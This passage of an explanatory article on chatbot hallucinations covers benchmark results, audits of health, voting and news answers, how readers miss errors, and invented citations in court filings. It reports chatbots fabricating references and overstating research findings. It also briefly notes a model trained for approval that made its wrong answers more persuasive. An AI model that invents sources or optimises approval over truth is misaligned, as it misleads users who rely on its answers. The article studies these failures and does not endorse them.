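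The grader also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims by hand. They agreed with each other on whether a source supported a claim 92.5% of the time, and the grader agreed with their joint verdict 87.9% of the time. The grader is accurate enough to trust a fall from 84% to 30%, but not to rank two models a couple of percentage points apart.

The hallucination rate in answers with citations tended to rise as the conversation went on, partly because models repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer appeared again later. In programming conversations, the rate tended to fall, because they usually began with a broad request and narrowed to fixing one function, which gave models less opportunity to make things up.

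In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about made-up artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. Models were more likely to abstain on the made-up items and to hallucinate about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure painting, unlike a made-up one, has left some trace in the training data, so a guess about it has some chance of being right. This finding is relevant to Claude's invented answer about Andrej Karpathy, where a familiar name seemed to make the model less likely to decline. It also means that a user who tests a chatbot by asking about something nonexistent may overestimate its reliability.

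### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Tests made up of difficult questions overstate how often a model errs in ordinary use, but models also get easy ones wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. In one, the model is shown a group of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

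The Google researchers tested whether a model that can answer such a question does so every time. They grouped the questions into families of four, an original and three close variants, and ran them repeatedly. For every family, the top five models answered correctly at least once in four tries. On a single attempt, they were right 96% to 98% of the time. But when these models had to be right every time across a family, they averaged 85.8%, and the weakest of the 12 models in the paper's main comparison scored 18.6%.

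Small error rates compound over a series of answers. If its errors fall at random, a model that is right 98% of the time will give four right answers in a row about 92% of the time, and one that is right 96% of the time will do so about 85% of the time. This matters little to a person with one photograph, who may notice a miscount, but a lot to a company that wants software to process thousands unattended.

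Scoring models on whether they are right every time across a family also makes the results easy to misquote. The summary above *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) states that the best model "fails nearly 8% of the time". That model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% for being right every time across a family. On a single attempt, the top models failed only 2% to 4% of the time.

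Even those rates are probably too high for easy questions in general, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. They ran these tests in May and June 2026. Of the wrong answers, 73% were in visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. Because most of these errors are misread pictures, they are weak evidence of how often a chatbot invents facts such as birthdays.

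### Health, civic and voting questions

Some testers start instead from questions the public might ask. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff marked by hand the repeated answers to 22 of these questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. They judged whether an answer was accurate, open about its sources and uncertainty, up to date, consistent from day to day, and balanced on questions that matter to democracy.

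Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind any of the more sensitive civic questions. Most of the faults were less obvious. Some chatbots presented an old policy or figure as current, several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout it, and one stopped giving a coherent answer it had given earlier.

Errors like these are hard to express as a percentage. A rule that holds only in England is correct for most British users but wrong for someone in Scotland, and the same answer can become false overnight. A tester who asked each question only once would also have missed either the Sunday answer or the Monday one. Full Fact's method is better suited to finding such errors than to estimating how common they are, because 22 questions are too few to represent everything people ask.

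A *BMJ Open* audit (2026) of chatbots' health answers reported a much worse figure. Researchers judged 49.6% of the answers "problematic", a looser standard than "false", and none of the five chatbots produced a fully accurate list of references. The tests took place in February 2025, so the models were nearly two years old by December 2026. The researchers also worded their prompts to draw out misinformation, which is a sensible way to look for weaknesses but makes the result a poor estimate for an average patient's question.

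Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good commissioned tests of seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), 14% of the chatbots' answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7% or 8%.

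Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the web version. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

Claude's poor result here seems at odds with its first place on AA-Omniscience. Fable 5.2 didn't exist in October, so the nonprofit must have tested an earlier model. The two tests also require different kinds of knowledge. A model can know many settled facts and still give last year's registration deadline, an error that an up-to-date source would do more to fix than a better memory.

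### What can be compared

The figures above have different numerators as well as different denominators.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Share of what | Age of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | A wrong answer | Questions not answered correctly | 2024 to November 2026 |
| HalluHard, except programming | A claim with a wrong or unsupportive source | Claims checked | Late 2025 |
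| HalluHard, programming | An invented package, import or function | Whole responses | Late 2025 |
| Humanity's First Exam | Any miss across a family | Families of questions | 2026 |
| *BMJ Open* audit | A problematic answer | All answers | In use in February 2025 |
| US voting test | A wrong or outdated answer | All answers | In use in October 2026 |

The questions, the standard and the chatbots all differ between the last two rows, so the drop from 49.6% to 14% in twenty months does not show that chatbots improved. A comparison is sound when two models are given the same questions and tools and scored the same way, provided the gap between them is larger than the noise in the marking.

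Few tests have run unchanged since 2024, but the first version of AA-Omniscience allows one comparison between older and newer models. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis used it to test Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released in July 2024, and found a hallucination rate of 51%. GPT-6 Astra had the same rate in September 2026. That rate alone would suggest that models had not changed in two years.

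Llama still made more errors than GPT-6 Astra. Like all but three of the models in the 2025 test, Llama gave more wrong answers than right ones. Given its hallucination rate of 51%, it must have got less than about 34% of the questions right and more than about 34% wrong. GPT-6 Astra got 63% right and roughly 20% wrong. It guessed just as readily when it didn't know the answer, but it knew far more of the answers.

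Other models have become more willing to abstain. In the 2025 test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had hallucination rates of roughly 80% or more. On the same version of the test in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51% and Gemini 4 Argon's was 15%. Net scores have also risen, from just above zero for the best models in the 2025 test to 43 for GPT-6 Astra.

HalluHard covers a shorter period but shows the same trend. Without search or extended reasoning, the average hallucination rate for OpenAI's models fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 (August 2025) to 58.8% for GPT-5.2 (December 2025). On SimpleQA, models that can search have almost no room left to improve. A search version of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reached 90% accuracy, and GPT-5 with search and reasoning reached 95.1%, while about 3% of the test's reference answers may be faulty.

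Models have become markedly more accurate since 2024 on the few measures that allow a fair comparison, but a higher overall score doesn't necessarily mean fewer false statements. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, the leading net score rose from 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon in late October 2026 to 67 for Claude Fable 5.2 in early December. Fable took the lead by answering many more questions correctly, but it also gave about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 4 or 5 for Carbon.

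## Why readers miss the errors

A wrong answer does little damage if the reader notices it. In April 2026 Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a research paper, and Claude wrote that the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper is about poetry workshops on environmental change, held with community groups in Manchester and Bristol. It has nothing to do with memory, and the figure doesn't appear in it. Illingworth caught the error only because he had co-written the paper. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) remarks that a number like 27% makes a sentence feel checked. A vaguer claim, that poetry may help memory, would have been less wrong but probably also less convincing.

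### Cues in place of checking

Nobody can check everything they read, so readers look for signs that a text is reliable. They tend to trust writing that is fluent, detailed, confident, tidily laid out and long enough to seem thorough. These signs are some evidence of reliability when a person wrote the text. Someone who knows nothing about a disease will struggle to write three well-organised pages on it with dates and doses, and an honest person who is unsure will usually say so.

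How much a cue is worth depends on how often it accompanies right and wrong answers:

odds of being right, given the cue = odds before × P(cue | right) / P(cue | wrong)

Suppose a person and a chatbot are each right 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1 (the numbers here are invented). The person gives precise figures in 80% of right answers but only 20% of wrong ones, so a precise figure raises the odds to 16 to 1, a 94% chance of being right. The chatbot gives precise figures in 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, so a precise figure leaves the chance at 80%. A reader who treats the chatbot like the person will be 94% sure of answers that are wrong one time in five.

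Language models provide these cues in both true and false text because style, like spelling, follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, whereas many facts don't. A model can therefore write a convincing entry for an investment fund that doesn't exist, and generating a false date takes no more computation than generating a true one. Later training can make wrong answers more persuasive, as happened when Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for winning people's approval. A list of references can be another such cue.

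### Truth by default and trust in machines

According to truth-default theory, which comes from research on lying, people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious, such as a motive to deceive or an obvious contradiction. This habit is sensible, since most people are honest most of the time and conversation would be impossible if everyone doubted every sentence. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) applies the theory to machine-written news. The theory also fits chatbots well, because a hallucination seldom triggers suspicion. A chatbot has no apparent motive to deceive anyone about a birthday, and a wrong date looks just like a right one.

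Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output despite evidence against it. Readers who believe by default should accept a false date as readily from a friend as from a chatbot, whereas readers with automation bias should accept it more readily from the chatbot.

The evidence for that advantage is mixed. In February 2024, researchers in Germany showed 1,059 adults the same information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, attributed either to a chatbot or to a scientist. Participants rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 on a seven-point scale and the chatbot's at 5.11. Both scores are well above the midpoint, so participants did trust the chatbot, but they didn't trust it more for being a machine.

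People may still rely on a source they rate slightly lower, because it is quick and already open in front of them. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites an earlier experiment with medical questions in which people who had an AI system's help checked facts less and did worse than people without it. This is more worrying than a high trust rating, since the participants were free to look things up but mostly had less reason to once an answer was on the screen.

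### What readers can tell from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge an answer from its text alone. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities the model had assigned, which participants couldn't see.

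The table gives the AUROC for each, where random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model and type of question | Model's own probabilities | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The models had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but most of it never reached the reader. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right.

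In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Some responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", with no reasons. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were correct. The average AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the responses with no reasons.

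Participants in the multiple-choice experiments then gave their own answers, and chose the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. More scepticism alone wouldn't have helped them, because they didn't know enough to find a better answer and had no chance to look one up.

The models are old, and the researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. The gap may well be larger or smaller with a current chatbot and everyday questions. The finding about length is less likely to be a product of old technology, because it concerns how people read.

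### Fluent and wrong, curt and right

Readers' ratings may not show whether a chatbot is accurate. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* describes research by communication scientists in which people rated an eloquent system that gave wrong information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

The two chatbots may have received equal ratings because accuracy made no difference, or because errors lowered the ratings and fluency raised them by the same amount. Either way, a developer who judged the chatbots by their ratings would have no reason to prefer the accurate one.

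Presentation can also sway people whose job is to evaluate answers. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academics assessed answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat in three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written which. They tended to give higher marks to longer answers and to those with more references, even when the references were irrelevant or the pages didn't exist. They rarely objected to information unrelated to the question, and one marked down a clear and complete answer for being too brief.

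In the last round, the researchers asked about things that don't exist. One question concerned changes to a "UNESCO Charter on AI Education". Gemini's answer correctly stated that no such charter existed, but then listed changes anyway. None of the three evaluators reported the problem, although their instructions for that round were to look for errors.

Oliveira and colleagues conclude that evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. That is plausible, but the study can't show it clearly, because the questions, the scoring forms and the evaluators' tiredness all changed from round to round. Three evaluators are also too few to establish how common these habits are. The study does show in detail how someone can read an answer attentively, comment on it and still miss the central mistake.

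### A friendly tone

A conversational manner is a cue that earlier reference works didn't have. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant, then had it give them false information. Participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). This held even for blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy.

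Liao and Sundar's explanation is almost the opposite of automation bias. They argue that many people think machines lack intuition and a human touch, and that a conversational style weakens this prejudice. If so, participants trusted the chatbot more because it seemed less like a machine.

Yazan and colleagues also found that people agreed with a warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with a neutral one's. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror (bottlenose dolphins, not Asian elephants). A warm or a neutral chatbot suggested an answer to each question, and three of its six suggestions were wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm made them err more often, so warmth may both cause errors and make people more likely to accept them.

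Politeness doesn't always have this effect. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, found that people taking a difficult quiz were less susceptible to a chatbot's errors when it was polite. A chatbot can be polite without being warm.

### Warnings and disclaimers

Many chatbots warn in small print that they make mistakes. In October 2023, researchers in Germany tested such a disclaimer on 508 adults. Everyone read a conversation in which a chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. One group also read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. Of the participants, 55% failed a check on what they had been told, but excluding them didn't change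 the result.

Everything the chatbot said about sunscreen was correct. A perfect warning would make readers doubt only false statements, so even that would have had no effect in this experiment. This result is therefore not a reason to dismiss disclaimers, though findings like it often lead people to do so.

In another experiment, researchers showed 419 participants genuine answers and versions with minor or major hallucinations, with or without a warning. The warning lowered the perceived accuracy of both kinds of hallucination but had no significant effect on that of the genuine answers.

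The Penn State experiment was less encouraging. Besides changing the chatbot's tone, Liao and Sundar showed some participants a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others got an optional button for checking it, or a button they had to click before continuing. According to McVerry, the icon alone didn't lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those with the optional button used it.

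People who chose to click the optional button may already have been more suspicious, which would exaggerate its benefit. The compulsory button avoids this problem but would be tiresome in daily use. The icon failed while the warning in the 419-person experiment worked, which suggests that details such as wording and prominence matter, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show which details.

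### Stated doubt

A chatbot could help readers more by sounding unsure when its internal confidence is low than by giving the same general warning with every answer. Readers do respond to such wording. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, they were much less confident in answers with "I am not sure" than in answers with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in answers with "I am sure".

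To estimate the effect of matching the wording to the model's probabilities, the researchers then kept only the ratings in which the two happened to agree, such as those where an unsure explanation accompanied a low probability. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the questions were no more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one, though outside an experiment it might prompt someone to look for it.

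A model's stated doubt is useful only if it reflects the model's actual confidence. Steyvers and colleagues produced their hedged explanations by instructing the models to sound unsure, and GPT-3.5 did so even when its answer was right. A model that hedges on request can also give fluent but bad reasons for doubt. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. Its hedged version added that velocity includes direction and that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together.

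Small differences in phrasing also affect how much people rely on wrong answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but" reduced this reliance more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

### Highlighting the doubtful parts

A long answer may contain one doubtful detail among twenty sound ones, and a single expression of doubt doesn't show which one. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more precise displays of uncertainty work better. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with fixed answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. Participants could search the web and open links before answering. One group saw no display of uncertainty, and each of the others saw one of three.

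| Display | What participants saw | Main effects, compared with no display |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | A bar showing one uncertainty score | Less confidence in their own answers |
| Reasoning steps | A diagram of claims for and against, each with a score | Less confidence in their own answers, less checking elsewhere |
| Individual words | Red shading, darker for less probable words | More agreement with the AI |

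None of the displays reliably improved the accuracy of people's answers. Shading suspect words in red made people agree with the AI more. One possible reason is that shading a few words makes the others look approved. If the model is confident about a false statement, that statement appears unshaded next to words marked as suspect.

Word probabilities are also a crude signal of truth, because the display shades a correct word if the model gives similar probabilities to two phrasings of the same fact.

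People who used the diagram of reasoning steps did fewer web searches and opened fewer links, apparently because they inspected the model's uncertainty scores instead of checking the facts. The model had also generated those scores, so they were not an independent check.

These results reflect the particular displays tested as much as they reflect precision. The researchers calculated uncertainty differently for each display, in line with current practice, and didn't select answers for which the scores were good. A display with a better detector might do better. Still, the study shows that adding accurate-looking detail about uncertainty can make people less careful.

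Helping readers check AI output may be more promising than telling them how much to trust it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways to help people judge AI-generated answers. Showing them relevant source passages or an AI-written explanation sped up their judgements without reducing overall accuracy. But the explanations also raised trust in the AI that had produced the answers, and people relied more on those answers when they were lists or summaries. Showing passages seems safer because readers don't have to search a long document but still judge the answer themselves.

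### Knowledge and training

Knowing a subject sometimes helps, as it did when Illingworth saw the false summary. But the three evaluators in the study by Oliveira and colleagues were academics who study communication technology, and they still let through Gemini's list of changes to a non-existent charter. Familiarity with the exact claim seems to protect people better than general expertise. Very few readers have that familiarity with what they ask a chatbot about, because those who do have little reason to ask.

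In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people with better chatbot literacy were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. So were people who consulted another AI source, but not those who used ordinary web search. This doesn't prove that a second chatbot is the better check, because participants chose whether and where to check, and those who asked another chatbot may have been more skilled to start with. Also, two chatbots trained on the same bad glossary would give the same wrong expansion of PGGB.

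Loth and colleagues looked for personal characteristics associated with good judgement of news. They collected 918 ratings from 154 people, who judged whether short news items, some written by language models, were legitimate. Familiarity with fake news correlated with accuracy (r = 0.29), accounting for about 8% of the variation between people. Political orientation hardly mattered. Some participants rated most items as fake and others rated most as legitimate, but neither tendency shows skill at telling the two apart.

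The researchers suggest that exposure to fake news could train people to recognise it. They acknowledge that their data can't establish this, because people who are already good at spotting fakes may also take more interest in them. They also see a sign of learning in how participants' ratings changed early in a session. But the change was in the average rating of whether a person or a machine had written the text, and an average can shift without any judgement becoming more accurate. A proper test would teach some people how chatbots go wrong, give others no training, and count the errors each group catches a few weeks later.

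### How often people check

Most people say they don't check AI output much. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by the accounting firm EY in which fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content. In another survey, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees trusted AI output without checking it, and more than half had made mistakes at work because they relied on it too much.

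Observed behaviour is similar. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) recorded how people used the sources shown beside chatbots' answers. Rates were highest for ChatGPT, where people hovered over about 22% of the sources and clicked on about 12%. Even so, satisfaction was high.

Checking an answer takes time and attention. People can look for a trusted source, ask a second chatbot or find someone who knows, and *Alignment Debt* (2025) treats this as hidden work that an unreliable system passes on to its users. Complex answers also seem harder to check. In *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a pilot study with about 22 people, 86% felt able to verify the answer to a simple problem, but only 59% felt able to do so for a complex one.

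### When a better chatbot gets less scrutiny

If people check less as chatbots improve, they lose part of the benefit. Let N be the number of statements someone reads, e the share that are wrong and c the share that the reader checks. If errors are as common among checked statements as among unchecked ones, and every check succeeds, then

errors that pass = N × e × (1 − c)

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's statements are wrong and a reader checks half of all its statements. Out of 1,000 statements, 100 are wrong and the reader misses 50 of them. The chatbot then improves until only 2% of its statements are wrong, and the reader, who now trusts it, checks just 5%. Of the 20 errors, the reader misses 19. The reader ends up with far fewer false beliefs than before, but now misses 95% of the errors instead of 50%.

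Real checks miss some errors. If a check catches only 60% of the errors it is applied to, 70 errors pass in the first case and between 19 and 20 in the second. The improvement looks larger than before because the reader's checking caught fewer errors to begin with.

It is reasonable for readers to check less as answers improve, because each error takes longer to find. According to Illingworth, tracing a claim to its source takes about two minutes. At that speed, a reader who checks claims at random needs about 20 minutes to find each error if 10% of claims are wrong, and about 100 minutes if 2% are. At the 2% rate, a reader who checks 50 claims also has about a 36% chance of finding no errors, and may conclude that the chatbot doesn't make mistakes.

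It is less certain that people behave this way. A direct test would give similar people chatbots with different error rates and record how their checking changed over several weeks. The experiment by Yazan and colleagues supports part of the argument. A browser extension recorded which pages participants visited, and their decision to check depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, not on the answer in front of them. Some always checked and others never did. If years of mostly correct answers increase that trust, checking should fall, but the experiment could not test this because it lasted only six questions and every participant saw a chatbot that was wrong half the time.

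In the study of how people use references, however, people rarely opened sources for any of the chatbots, including Qwen, whose references were less accurate. If checking is already rare when a chatbot is unreliable, it can't fall much further as accuracy improves. With readers still checking a quarter of statements, cutting the error rate from 10% to 2% would reduce the errors they miss from 75 to 15 per 1,000 statements, and they would get the full benefit of the improvement.

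People who used to check carefully have the most to lose. A researcher who verified 90% of the older chatbot's statements would have missed 10 errors per 1,000 statements. If the same researcher checks only 5% of the better chatbot's statements, 19 errors per 1,000 get through. The researcher would have to check half of the better chatbot's statements to miss no more errors than before.

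## Answers with sources: search, summaries and invented references

Many chatbots now search the web and give references, which should make their answers easier to check. In May 2025 the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT who the Pope was. It named Francis, who had died in April, and one of its two references led to the Wikipedia article about Yle. The example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Anyone who opened the link would have seen that it was irrelevant, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to Reeves's *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (2026).

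### From a question to a cited answer

A chatbot with web search usually works in five steps. The system turns the question into search terms, a search engine ranks the matching pages, the system selects passages from the top results, the model summarises them, and the system adds references. An error at any step can spoil the answer.

The search terms may leave out something the question took for granted, such as the year. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked Copilot who had won the legislative elections, Copilot gave the 2024 result, although Portugal had voted again a month earlier. A search that didn't specify the year could cause this error, as could a ranking that put older pages first. Someone who sees only the answer can't tell which cause was responsible.

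An outdated page can rank highly because it matches the query well. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Other pages never reach the model. Perplexity answered that RTP had no information on why people hate Tesla, although RTP had published articles about it. Perplexity also found nothing on the Georgian public broadcaster's website about Elon Musk giving a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the site, he hadn't given one.

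A search tool can choose a source that is relevant but unsuitable. When Radio France asked Perplexity why people hate Tesla, part of the answer came from a satirical column. The answer presented as fact that arriving in a Tesla at a "left-wing" family dinner can provoke hostile reactions. The column exists and the summary may have been faithful to it, but the answer did not indicate that the column was satirical.

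A model can distort a good source when summarizing it. According to a White House page, Donald Trump imposed tariffs on Canada and Mexico to punish them for not doing enough about fentanyl trafficking. Gemini cited the page but wrote that the tariffs were on certain goods, "including fentanyl-related items". Models also rewrite quotations. A union leader told the BBC that members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts", which Perplexity changed to "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions", still in quotation marks. Of the 1,053 answers in the study with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them.

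Finally, a reference may not support the sentence it follows. The Canadian broadcaster CBC asked Gemini how the Los Angeles fires had started. Gemini credited several statements to CBC News, but none of its five references led to CBC, and one of those statements linked to the American broadcaster NPR. Yle's reviewers use the term "ceremonial citations" for references that make an answer look well researched but don't support it.

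### The EBU and BBC study

In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions from real audiences, in 14 languages, to the free versions of four chatbots. Journalists at each broadcaster then rated the answers, 2,709 in all, for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster.

| Chatbot | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
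|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Only 20% of the answers had significant problems with accuracy, so the 45% should not be read as the share that were false. The accuracy figure ranged from 18% to 22% across the four chatbots. Gemini raised the overall 45% considerably, since the other three averaged about 34%. It gave no link to any specific page in 42% of its answers.

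The broadcasters' wording of the questions may have made Gemini look worse. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use BBC News sources where possible", which few users would add. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have followed this instruction by naming the broadcaster without linking to it. The reviewers also had a stake in the results, because the chatbots were using their employers' journalism, and CBC/Radio-Canada was suing OpenAI over copyright. But they knew their own stories well enough to notice errors that most readers would miss.

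The results depended heavily on the question. 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of its answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, which is unlikely to be chance, though the BBC had also switched from paid to free versions of some chatbots. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance, with only 362 answers in one round and 237 in the other.

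The EBU doesn't appear to have repeated the study in 2026. It was still citing the 2025 figures that July, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's annual survey were using chatbots for news. The EBU study tested models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so its percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots.

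A more recent and narrower audit by Haus Research checked 1,826 references that Perplexity had given for factual claims about 210 technology companies. In September 2026, Haus reported that 34.7% of them led to pages that wouldn't open or contained none of the cited figures, according to The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026). Such a test can overstate the failure rate, because some pages block automated visitors but open normally for a person. It can also understate the rate, because a page can pass if it contains the cited number in a different context, such as revenue for another year.

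### Scientific summaries that claim too much

An answer can mislead even if its facts and references are right. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get facts right but fail on context and judgement. This problem has been well measured in summaries of scientific papers.

In a summary of a trial of dulaglutide, Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes. The original abstract reported only that two particular weekly doses worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people treated with or without metformin or basal insulin, and that the drug had no effect on their body mass index. The summary has the right drug, disease and patients, but a doctor who read only the summary might think the trial had established that the drug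 is safe for years of use. The drug may be safe for that long, but a 26-week trial can't show it.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this kind of overstatement in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of the three things below, shown with examples from the study.

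| What makes it broad | Original abstract | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| It describes people in general, not the participants | Disinformation harmed participants' beliefs about climate change | Disinformation undermines individuals' beliefs about climate change |
| It uses the present tense | Coffee did not result in significantly more early heartbeats | Coffee does not significantly increase early heartbeats |
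| It recommends an action | The results support using the Mediterranean diet | The Mediterranean diet should be considered as a preferred approach |

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% contained a broad conclusion. The next table shows how often summaries of these abstracts contained one, first with a simple request for a summary and then with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
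|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models overstate more. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested that explanation. The instruction might also have produced longer summaries, which have more room for broad claims.

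The medical articles all had summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, written by specialists for other doctors. These expert summaries weren't significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. For summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times those for the experts' summaries. The difference in frequency is smaller than this ratio of odds might suggest. If, hypothetically, 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, the figure for the models would be about 76%, which is less than twice as high.

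The measure is strict because it counts a present-tense verb as much as a missing dose. Many scientists also write their own conclusions in the present tense, so the percentages overstate how many summaries would seriously mislead a doctor. The comparison with experts is more informative because the researchers applied the same standard to both. It may not hold for other human writers, such as university press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate.

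The models date from March 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Not all of them overstated the research, since none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. An automatic reference check wouldn't have caught the overstatements in the other models' summaries, because each summary was about a real paper.

### Invented cases in court

Errors in an answer are harder to correct once someone has copied them into a lasting record. In 2025 the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, cited two non-existent cases in a document for the High Court. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a passage saying that the Guardian understood the reference came from an AI answer generated during a web search.

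Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that a junior barrister then carried the two cases over into a second document. The court had them when it considered whether the challenge could proceed, but nobody noticed that they were invented. Junior counsel eventually questioned them internally, shortly before the other side did. The CPS then reviewed 78 of the prosecutor's cases.

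Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of such cases called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. The database had 2,334 entries in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Vaquill (2026) reports that 1,492 of the 2,184 entries in October were from the United States, partly because American court records are easier to search. Most cases involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

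The number of cases per quarter seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. He largely credits better AI models and tools. However, he adds some cases late, so the figures for recent quarters will probably rise. Of the 150 entries added between 10 October and Robert's article of 23 November, at most 117 can be from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 must be older. The count would also fall if fake cases gave way to subtler errors that courts are less likely to notice.

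Charlotin doesn't think hallucinations are a major problem for the courts, given how few cases involve them. That is reasonable when courts handle millions of cases a year, but the database can't show whether he is right because it leaves out every invented case that nobody caught.

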